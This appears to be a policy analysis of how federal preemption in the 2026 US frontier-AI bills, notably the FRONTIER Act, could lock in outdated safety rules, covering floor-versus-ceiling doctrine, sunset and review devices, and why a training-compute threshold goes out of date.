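# Keeping a preemptive federal standard for frontier AI up to date

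## How federal preemption can turn a standard into a ceiling

Under the doctrine of preemption, US federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. In 2026 Congress is considering bills that would set national safety rules for frontier AI models and stop states from adding their own rules on the same subjects. The bills define frontier models as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AI models change within months, but federal statutes can go decades without an amendment.

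The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish the procedures they use to find and reduce catastrophic risks. It would also bar states indefinitely from putting new obligations on developers in the same area, including any duty to publish the results of tests for such risks. Suppose the bill becomes law in 2026 and is still in force, unrevised, in 2036. By then researchers have a much better test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and the California legislature wants every developer to publish its score. The outdated federal rule doesn't require developers to publish the score, and federal law prevents California from requiring it. The national standard has become the most that any American government requires. The bill does let a Commerce Department official revise some of its requirements, which might prevent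 this outcome.

### Floors and ceilings

*Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), explains that preemption can be express or implied. It is express when a statute contains a clause that displaces state law. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for example, prohibits state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that this clause displaced a set of California slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules.

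Preemption is implied when a court infers from a statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant state law to give way. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs argued that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. The Supreme Court held that the vehicle safety law's preemption clause did not cover their claims, but still blocked them because federal regulators had wanted carmakers to offer a "variety and mix" of restraints. In 2011 the Court let a similar claim about a rear seatbelt go ahead because giving carmakers a choice of belts had not been a significant federal aim. So even if Congress writes a narrow preemption clause, courts may find that the statute also preempts state law outside that clause.

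A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed. The federal statute on electronic fund transfers sets a floor, since a state law on the subject survives if it gives consumers greater protection. A ceiling is a federal rule that states may not exceed. Once a federal motor vehicle safety standard is in effect, a state may keep its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical. Whether a ceiling also blocks damages suits can depend on a word or two. Adkins and colleagues report that the Supreme Court ordinarily reads a ban on state "requirements" to cover the duties that judges enforce in damages suits, but that it read a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety to allow such suits.

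Whether a federal disclosure duty is a floor or a ceiling depends on the law's clause about the states, which is why that clause draws so much of the criticism. When the draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act came out in June 2026, Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn a floor into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

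### Why the text tends to stay as written

Amending a federal statute takes the same steps as passing one. The bill normally needs the approval of a committee and a floor majority in each chamber, and most bills also need sixty votes to end debate in the Senate. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president must sign it. If the two-year Congress ends first, the sponsors have to start again. Each of these stages is a veto point, meaning that opponents can stop the bill by winning there alone.

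The current effort gives some idea of how hard it is to pass such a law. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described a difficult path through both chambers and a White House skeptical of strict requirements. Within ten days of the draft's release, groups representing industry, civil society and labor had all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors introduced the revised bill on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of September. A bill to update the statute in 2031 would have to go through the same process from the beginning.

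Friction applies to every federal statute, though, and Congress does amend some of them. What preemption changes is who wants an amendment.

While the states are free to legislate, a company that sells nationwide faces one state's law this year and another's the next, which gives it a reason to ask Congress for a single law to replace them. The law professor Roderick Hills made this incentive the center of his case against preemption. In *Against Preemption*, Hills (2007) argued that Congress prefers to avoid politically sensitive issues, handing them to agencies and concentrating on services to constituents. When state politicians regulate businesses, those businesses turn to Washington for relief and so put the issue on the national agenda. Hills wanted businesses to be the ones who have to ask Congress to act, because they have steadier incentives to seek preemption than anyone has to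 oppose it. Opponents of preemption tend to fight through publicity rather than congressional procedure, which makes the debate more visible. His argument does not depend on the states being good regulators. In a line that Adkins and colleagues quote, Hills wrote that "state regulation makes Congress a more honest and democratically accountable regulator".

The 2026 bill fits the pattern, since it followed state laws on the same subjects. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the state laws the preemption clause targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all on frontier AI safety. The order of events does not prove that the state laws caused the bill, but companies do seem to want a federal law. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that it generally supported the June draft but objected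 to its "aggressive auditing regime".

Hills was writing about how courts should read unclear statutes, and his argument ends when Congress preempts state law. After that, the incentives he describes reverse. The companies have the bar on state law they wanted, and any new federal bill might add duties or reopen the bar, so they have reason to leave the statute alone and to use the veto points to block anyone who tries to change it. People who want stricter rules must now be the ones to go to Congress, and Hills's account gives little reason to expect them to be as persistent as the companies were. Companies may still lobby to change an outdated rule that costs them money, but there is no particular reason to expect the changes they ask for to add protection.

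Hills's claim that state laws force Congress to act is open to doubt. Democracy Journal's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* describes members of Congress who find it safer to avoid substantive legislation and gladly leave hard decisions to states and cities. On that view, state laws can also relieve the pressure on Congress to act. The article looks to state laws that affect people elsewhere to supply that pressure. AI looks like a strong case, since a duty that California puts on a developer affects a product used in every state. Hills's mechanism should therefore work better for frontier AI than for, say, barbers' licenses.

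Preemption also cuts off a source of evidence. A document from Trahan's office described the June draft as "federalizing" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which means Congress had state texts to copy from. If the bar takes effect, no state will have a newer version in force in 2031, and whoever drafts the amendment will have to work from theory or foreign law.

A federal ceiling can also cut off lawsuits, which are another source of evidence. Two Supreme Court rulings on drug labels, both described in Adkins and colleagues, illustrate this. The maker of a brand-name drug may strengthen its warning without waiting for the Food and Drug Administration, so in 2009 the Court let a patient sue such a company for an inadequate label. But the maker of a generic drug must copy the brand-name label, so in 2011 the Court held that federal law preempted the same kind of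 suit. A patient who takes the generic may suffer the same injury from the same missing warning, but the company that sold the drug faces no legal pressure as a result.

The law professor William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that federal floors, which guard against too much risk, differ in kind from ceilings, which guard against too much regulation. A floor leaves state legislatures, state agencies and courts working on the problem, each with its own incentives and ways of finding facts. A ceiling, which Buzbee preferred to call a "unitary federal choice", puts the whole decision in one institution at one time. That institution may lack information, be influenced by the industry it regulates, or be slow. States can add to a floor that is set too low, but if a ceiling is too low, everyone has to wait for the institution that set it to correct the mistake. The Center for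 Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* notes that California and Connecticut have adopted stricter air quality standards than the federal floors set under the Clean Air Act.

A floor is easier to correct than a ceiling only when the federal standard is too weak. A floor that is too high is as hard for states to fix as a ceiling that is too low, since no state may go below it. People who think overregulation is the likelier mistake with AI will therefore find Buzbee's argument much less persuasive, and the logic of floors and ceilings gives them no reason to change their minds. Buzbee also wrote that federal ceilings had until recently been rare, so his case rested more on general knowledge of how regulation fails than on examples of ceilings that had become outdated. The few older ceilings, such as the one on cigarette labels, can be used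 to test his theory.

### The case for a single national rule

Defenders of preemption argue that it helps businesses that operate across state lines. Without preemption, the lawyer Alan Untereiner wrote in a 2010 article that Adkins and colleagues quote, national businesses face "complicated, overlapping, and sometimes even conflicting legal regimes". Sponsors of the 2026 bill make the same argument. Representative Scott Peters praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a fifty-state patchwork in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

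The patchwork argument is weakest for disclosure rules and gets stronger as rules reach into the design of the model. Even skeptics accept preemption in some cases, and the Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption, Part Two* names two: physical mandates that clash, and differences between states that destroy economies of scale. A carmaker cannot build one door to two incompatible specifications, but an AI developer can publish two reports with some duplicated work. State rules on how to train a model would be more serious, because a developer trains a model once, at great expense, and sells it everywhere. States may also reduce some of the patchwork themselves. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *A Defense of Regulatory Federalism* reports Domenic Powell's reply that states frequently harmonize their regulatory programs.

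Uniformity can also come about less agreeably, when the strictest state sets the rule for all the others. If one state requires an incident report in fifteen days and another requires it in three, a company will probably build its procedures around three. Residents of the other forty-nine states then bear part of the cost of a law their representatives never voted on. The opposite also happens, when a lenient state attracts developers and people elsewhere bear the risk of an accident. A federal floor solves the second problem, but only a ceiling restrains the strict state, which seems the best reason for having one.

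Another argument for preemption is expertise. Untereiner contrasted federal regulators, who have technical knowledge and a national view, with municipal officials, elected state judges and lay juries. Few state legislatures employ people who can evaluate a frontier model. But the argument assumes that federal experts are actively reviewing the standard, so it is a much stronger reason to defer to a rule that an agency re-examined last year than to a number that Congress put in a statute ten years ago.

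The last argument, which Buzbee presents as part of the free-market position, is that a single federal choice lets manufacturers plan with confidence about the regulations they face. Clashing mandates, costs to neighbors and scarce expertise are all reasons to have one rule at a time, but only planning is a reason to keep the same rule for ten years. A company about to spend billions of dollars on a training run wants to know what the law will be when the run ends. Yet it needs only a few years of notice, which revision on a published schedule can provide, so a preemptive statute can be uniform without being permanent. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Representative Erin Houchin, who helped release the June draft, defended it both as a clear national standard and as a way to keep Congress engaged while the technology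 evolves.

### Devices for keeping a preemptive rule current

Legislators have tried several ways to set a uniform national rule without making it permanent. Some make the federal rule easier to change, while others put a condition or time limit on the preemption of state law. The table shows each approach separately, although statutes often combine two or three.

| Device | What it changes | Who must act | What happens if nobody acts |
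|---|---|---|---|
| Power to revise | An agency may alter the rule, for example the amount of training computation above which duties apply | The agency | The old rule stays, and so does the bar on state law |
| Review duty | An agency must re-examine the rule at fixed intervals | The agency, or a court if someone sues | The old rule and the bar both stay |
| Fallback standard | A rule already in the statute takes effect if the agency misses a deadline | Congress, once, in advance | The fallback replaces the old rule; the bar stays |
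| Conditional preemption | The bar begins, or continues, only if the agency has acted | The agency | States may regulate |
| State waiver | One state may get permission to exceed the federal rule | The state applies and the agency decides | The old rule and the bar both stay |
| Sunset clause on the bar | The bar ends on a set date unless Congress renews it | Congress | States may regulate; the federal rule stays |
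| Sunset clause on the whole law | The rule and the bar end together | Congress | States may regulate; no federal rule remains |
| Reopener | A defined event, such as a serious accident, requires or permits reconsideration | Usually the agency | The old rule and the bar both stay |

The last column is the test for every case that follows, because the incentives above predict inaction. A device that works only when someone acts may fail in the very circumstances for which Congress adopted it. Relying on Congress's foresight instead is also risky, as climate policy illustrates. In *State Greenhouse Gas Regulation, Federal Climate Change Legislation, and the Preemption Sword*, Buzbee treats partial failure of a national emissions law as inevitable, and considers a cap that turns out too high or too slow and science that changes after Congress has legislated.

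Federal preemption can leave no rule at all, which is worse than a rule that is never updated. *Null Preemption* (2010) observes that most writing on the subject assumes that when federal law displaces state law, a federal standard takes its place. The article's title refers to the case where states may not regulate and there is no federal rule either. A statute can cause this by accident if its bar on state law takes effect on the day of enactment and the agency never finishes the regulations that were supposed to replace state law.

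Where the column reads "States may regulate", a state still has to pass a law, and perhaps none will. But the companies can no longer be sure of that, so they again have a reason to ask Congress for a new federal rule.

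## What the 2026 federal bills let the government change later

The text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives leaves most of the updating to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. This official could make some of the bill's requirements stricter by regulation. The size thresholds for covered developers could only go up, so any change would reduce the number of developers covered. Only Congress could change the bill's bar on state law.

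### Requirements an official could tighten

The bill sorts developers into tiers. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish a report on each new model no later than the model's release. If the company has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, it must also publish a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a licensed outside assessor.

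Section 3(b) gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. The Under Secretary must then review them at least once a year and update them as "necessary or appropriate". These updates are the bill's best answer to the ceiling problem. The Under Secretary could, for example, require every framework to include the better bioweapon test of 2036. California would not need its own law to make the scores public, because the bill already requires developers to publish the results of the risk assessments they run under their frameworks, except for any trade secrets and security details.

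All of this depends on the Under Secretary acting. The yearly review can end with no change, and the bill does not require the Under Secretary to publish its findings, although it does require a published explanation after each review of the size thresholds. Outsiders who think the framework requirements are out of date might therefore have no decision to challenge. The bill authorizes no money for the reviews, and its only fee pays for a register of developers. The draft that preceded it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), or GAAIA, authorized $100 million a year for three years for the agency that would have administered its rules.

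The Commerce Department's attitude also matters. Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, wrote that the June draft's value depended on Commerce doing a decent job. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he wrote that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism of AI safety concerns. He still saw value in putting the legal powers in place early, in case a later shock created the will to use them.

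For the largest developers, some updating could happen without new regulation. Their outside assessors must judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The standard contains no number, so an assessor can apply it as readily to a model from 2035 as to one from 2026. License applicants must explain how they will keep their methods current, and the Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's license if technology has made the assessor's methods obsolete. This part of the bill may stay current the longest, but it covers only a few companies, and the bill itself sets no penalty for a developer that ignores an assessor's advice. The Under Secretary's licensing rules would have to address when corrective action becomes mandatory.

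The definition of catastrophic risk is much less flexible. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but only if the model helped with certain weapons, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The Under Secretary cannot add to this list, which has already changed once, when the July bill added help with cyber weapons that the June draft had left out. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) credited a rival draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act by addressing the risks of AI that automates AI research. If the FRONTIER Act had passed in July, adding a new category of risk would already require an act of Congress.

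### A threshold that only goes up

Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary "increase", but not lower, the amounts of computation, revenue and spending that bring a developer into each tier. The Under Secretary must review these thresholds at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the decision with its basis. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication.

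The criteria for using this power don't fit the power itself. Under section 3(f)(2), each threshold should be set to best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't. The official must consider inflation, the cost of training, and advances in algorithms and hardware. Inflation is a reason to raise a dollar threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation.

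Suppose a review in 2029 finds that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations can give serious help with a biological weapon. Under the criteria, the threshold should be below that number, but the Under Secretary can only leave it at 10²⁶ and ask Congress to act. It is unclear whether the official could even reverse an earlier increase that turned out to be a mistake.

The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, calls the rulemaking authority "narrow" and describes the threshold power as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk". The government can only raise the threshold, so it can use this power if the law covers too many developers but not if it covers too few.

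One argument for a one-way power is that it assures smaller developers that no official can bring them under the law without a vote in Congress. Another is that it lets the official release companies whose models have become ordinary as training gets cheaper. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, praised the bill for focusing only on a handful of companies. A one-way power would be a fair trade in a law without preemption, since states could regulate a dangerous developer that the federal threshold missed, but the FRONTIER Act also restricts the states.

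The bill may restrict states even where no federal duty applies. Its bar on state incident reporting covers incidents involving "an AI model", with no minimum size. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10²⁷ in 2030, a company training at 3 × 10²⁶ would no longer owe federal incident reports, and California apparently could not require them either. The result is less clear for disclosure and audits. Those parts of the bar concern "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks from frontier models, so a state could argue that they don't cover smaller models. Congress could resolve this by limiting the bar to developers that owe the matching federal duty.

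### When the bar on state law begins and ends

Section 9 covers three subjects: disclosure of how developers handle catastrophic risks, audits and other outside checks on that work, and incident reports to government. States keep their generally applicable laws, rules for companies that use AI rather than develop it, laws protecting minors, and rules on their own purchases. A state law that directly required developers to include a shutdown mechanism in their models seems to fall outside all three subjects, but a court might still find implied preemption, as the Supreme Court did in *Geier*, a case about airbags.

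The bar has no expiry date. It also has no start date, so it would take effect when the president signed the bill, before most of the federal duties begin.

| Time | What begins under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Enactment | The bar on state law; reports on newly released models |
| 180 days | Deadline for the rules on frameworks and assessors, and for a channel to receive incident reports |
| One year | Safety frameworks and yearly compliance audits for large developers |
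| One year after the first available assessor gets a license | Outside assessment of the largest developers' safeguards |

For up to a year, states might be unable to enforce their own framework laws while no federal law required a framework. The gap would end on a set date, when the federal duty to publish a framework begins whether or not the Under Secretary has issued a regulation. Without a regulation, developers would have to follow only the general list of topics in the statute.

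The last row is more worrying. If the Under Secretary never licenses an assessor, the duty to hire one never begins, but states still may not impose a substitute. This is the null preemption that the previous section described, and a missed deadline alone would cause it. Nothing in section 9 makes the bar on states depend on whether federal rules exist or are current.

The bar on state laws could also outlast the federal duties if a court struck down the duties. They make companies publish statements about their products, which invites a free speech challenge, and the bill has no clause that would restore state authority if the challenge succeeded.

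### What counts as a new obligation

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The bill does not define "new", and different readings of the word lead to quite different results.

The word could refer to time. In that case, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would stay in force as they stood when the federal law passed, leaving no gap in the first year. The states would lose only the power to strengthen those laws.

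"New" could also refer to content, so that an obligation is new if it goes beyond federal law. States could then keep or copy requirements that match the federal ones. Each time the Under Secretary tightened a federal requirement, states could match it, but they could not adopt the stricter requirement first.

The sponsors seem to have wanted a stronger clause, since their summary describes it as "aimed at" the three state laws. For the clause to displace those laws entirely, a court would have to treat every obligation a state imposes as new, which would make the word "new" redundant. Courts usually try to avoid such readings, and they often give a sponsor's summary little weight.

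GAAIA was clearer on this point because it said no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating AI model development. California could argue that Congress dropped "continue in effect" to spare existing laws, while a developer could point to "enforce", which the July bill keeps. The courts might take years to decide, and until then developers would lack the certainty that preemption is supposed to give them.

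### What the states would lose

The state laws also have update clauses, but none is very strong. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, SB 53 requires regular work on its definitions, similar to the yearly recommendations in the June draft. The RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services some power to write rules. Bullock points out that SB 315 gives Illinois officials no explicit rulemaking power. However, it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which can change without a new law.

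Bullock doubts that the states could do much with these clauses. He argues that Illinois lacks the capacity to run a technical auditing program for out-of-state companies, and that practical and constitutional limits may hold back New York's regulator. He also says that xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that covers its practices only in cursory terms, and that California has no realistic way to improve it. A federal official with the power to set minimum requirements could demand more.

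State law has kept changing because legislatures keep passing new laws. California gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident. New York and Illinois chose 72 hours, and Illinois also required independent audits. The June federal draft copied California's 15 days, and seven weeks later the FRONTIER Act switched to 72 hours. Under either of the narrower readings of "new", the three existing laws might largely survive, but states would stop improving on one another's laws.

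Without later updates, the federal standard would remain fairly modest. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act keeps much of the same list. Congress would therefore start from what the companies already did, and most later improvements would have to come through the Under Secretary's yearly review.

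### The June draft's three-year limit

GAAIA, by contrast, had a sunset clause, in the earlier table's terms, on nearly the whole frontier safety regime. Its bar on state law would have ended three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. So would its transparency section, its audit section, Commerce's power to write transparency rules, and the new statutory basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the agency in charge. The whistleblower protections had no expiry date.

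The draft gave no official the power to raise or lower the compute threshold. Instead, from January 2028, the agency's director would have sent Congress a yearly report recommending updates to the definitions and identifying any gaps in the agency's powers. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, it would have received two of these reports before the law expired. Developers would have had a year to publish their first frameworks, so the duty to publish them would have been in force for only two years.

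An expiry date for the federal rules gives people who want regulation less reason to let them lapse. But if Congress does nothing, the states get their authority back and the federal government loses its auditors, its reporting system and the office that ran them. States would have to rebuild these under their own laws. Congress could have kept the federal rules and let only the bar on state laws expire. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* describes such a proposal, in which a three-year ban on several kinds of state AI law would lapse automatically and every other provision would stay in force.

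Between June and July the sponsors narrowed the bar on state laws and removed its end date. GAAIA would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" model development, which Bullock thought would reach well beyond frontier safety to laws such as Texas's ban on building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The FRONTIER Act limits the bar to three subjects and protects child safety laws. The trade looks reasonable if the main concern is how many state laws are displaced in 2026, but much less so if it is what states might need to do in 2031, when the bar would still apply.

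### The dispute over locking in a 2026 framework

Bullock worried most that the June draft would preempt laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects AI's risks to become harder to deny as its capabilities grow, and laws that are politically unrealistic now to become possible. Since states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, he feared "locking in a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely".

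Bullock's word "indefinitely" is odd for a draft with a three-year limit, unless one expects Congress to keep renewing it. The word fits the FRONTIER Act better, though Bullock was not writing about that bill. Brad Carson's objection to a federal ceiling is also stronger against the July version, because the ceiling no longer expires after three years.

Bullock is open to a federal law. He thinks only the federal government can build the staff and experience to run a serious regime, and that doing so will take years. He described swapping the states' transparency, audit and incident laws for strong federal versions as "a very reasonable compromise". The FRONTIER Act comes close to that swap in the subjects it covers. His remaining concern is whether the federal versions would stay strong, which depends on the Under Secretary.

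Bullock also thinks delay is harmful. In June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. He treats the episode as a sign that, without a statute, officials improvise with powers Congress designed for something else.

The sponsors want uniform rules and say they also want those rules to stay current. Representative Jay Obernolte said in Ripon Advance that Congress must make sure the framework "keeps pace without undermining American innovation". The White House has pushed harder for uniformity. The administration tried and failed to get preemption into two bills in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. One attempt began as a ten-year pause on state AI laws and was cut to five years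 before the Senate removed it 99 to 1, the Future of Privacy Forum reports.

None of this requires a permanent bar. A bar that lasted only as long as the Under Secretary kept up with the yearly reviews would still give developers a single national standard while it lasted. The better defense of the FRONTIER Act's approach is political. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about a bill that does not constrain regulation at the state or federal level (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If those members hold the deciding votes, adding an expiry date could lose the bill its majority, and Congress would have to choose between a federal law that may become outdated and no federal law.

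### The autumn drafts

Two later proposals show how far apart the drafters are on whether the law should change over time.

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so the public could not check whether the bill had a review or expiry clause.

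A duty of care like this one may need less updating than a list of required documents, because what counts as careful design can change with the technology, as it does in ordinary negligence law. But someone still has to decide what care requires, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October after the company had circulated it privately in Congress, is at the other extreme. *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would preempt some state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, much like the FRONTIER Act. But as Hashim describes it, the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With those state laws preempted, only Congress could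 strengthen the rules. An expiry date on the preemption would have eventually let the states do so too. Nat Purser of AVERI, whom Hashim quotes, argued that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

Cimino replied that Congress should override state AI safety law only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be narrow. He said Anthropic planned to rewrite its wording to make clear that states keep an important role in areas such as evaluator standards. That change would matter a good deal, because the draft stops Commerce from setting those standards. Mowshowitz answered that the draft fell far short of a very strong federal standard.

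### How courts and Congress can undo an update

Even a willing Under Secretary would have to defend each update in court. Federal judges used to generally accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court also accepted that Congress sometimes deliberately leaves a choice to an agency, for instance by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". In those cases, a judge checks that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly, but does not make the choice for it.

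Section 3(b) of the FRONTIER Act uses that word, so a regulation that added a new test to the minimum requirements for frameworks looks fairly safe. A regulation that barred developers from releasing a model scoring above a certain level would be riskier. The bill requires a framework to include information on how a developer decides whether to release a model, and a developer could argue that this gives the Under Secretary power over the document but not the decision. A judge would owe the Under Secretary's view no deference. Bullock raised a similar concern about enforcing the June draft's audits, and advised Congress to write the power into the statute because courts have been skeptical of agencies that read their authority broadly.

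On the compute threshold, *Loper Bright* changes little. No theory of deference would have turned "increase" into "decrease".

Congress can cancel an update too. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can void a rule by passing a joint resolution that the president signs. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution if it comes up within a set period, so a simple majority is enough. The agency may not then issue a rule that is substantially the same unless a later law allows it. Congress canceled sixteen rules this way in 2017 and 2018, after a change of administration.

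This procedure has a lopsided effect in a preemptive statute. Suppose the Under Secretary tightens the framework requirements late in 2028, and a new president and Congress void the change in 2029. The old requirements return, the bar on state law stays, and no later Under Secretary may adopt substantially the same change. Restoring the stricter version would normally take sixty votes in the Senate. The procedure could also cancel an increase in the compute threshold, so it does not always favor weaker rules, but the bar on state law would remain in either case.

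### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In November Trahan proposed a revision that would make the federal rules a minimum and keep stronger state laws. Under that version, neglecting the yearly review would do far less harm, since any state could adopt stronger rules on its own. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

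## How a training-compute threshold goes out of date

The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) operations dates from 2023. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a mass of data. The threshold refers to the total number of additions and multiplications this takes, although some news reports have wrongly given it as operations per second. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly took about a fifth of the threshold to train, according to Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*.

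Developers can calculate a model's training compute from their own records, but outsiders have to estimate it. They usually count six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. When a company publishes neither the parameter count nor the token count, Epoch AI estimates compute from the chips used and the length of the training run, or from the model's test scores. Estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a regulator would depend on developers' own figures for any model near the threshold.

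President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) introduced the 10²⁶ threshold and made developers report the results of safety tests on models above it. Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) associated 10²⁶ with a training cost of about $100 million and 10²⁵ with about $10 million. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at 10²⁶. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reported that the people who wrote such rules called them an imperfect starting point for separating existing models from the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois put the same number in their laws, and both House bills followed them.

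### Covering too many models

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶. Two months later there were two such models available to the public, and about 30 above 10²⁵, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The same paper forecast 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148, and 165 above 10²⁵, with an interval of 103 to 306. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its 2030 figure ranged from 61 if investment stalled to 528 if it boomed.

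These forecasts may be too high. Epoch AI assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3, that would put them near 7 × 10²⁷ by now. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, recently put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure is round and companies seldom publish theirs, but growth does seem to have slowed for a time. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

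Covering too many models also imposes a fairly small burden under the FRONTIER Act, because a small company that crosses 10²⁶ only has to report on its new models and any serious incidents. Sacks is more worried about Anthropic's draft, which sets the threshold at 10²⁵. He wrote in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported.

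### Missing dangerous ones

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations of training in 2026 before it can give serious help with a biological weapon. If better algorithms and data divide that requirement by three each year, it will fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2028 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2029. At Clark's 2024 prices, the 2029 training run would cost about $4 million.

The developer of this model would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary of Commerce also could not suspend the model under the bill's emergency power, which applies only to frontier models, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

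The threefold rate is close to an estimate based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that study's finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Most estimates using newer models are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common scale of ability, estimated about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute. The rate was 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the author combined the levels, and he expected about 20-fold over the next year. After reviewing this literature, Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold,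 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Needed after two years | Needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
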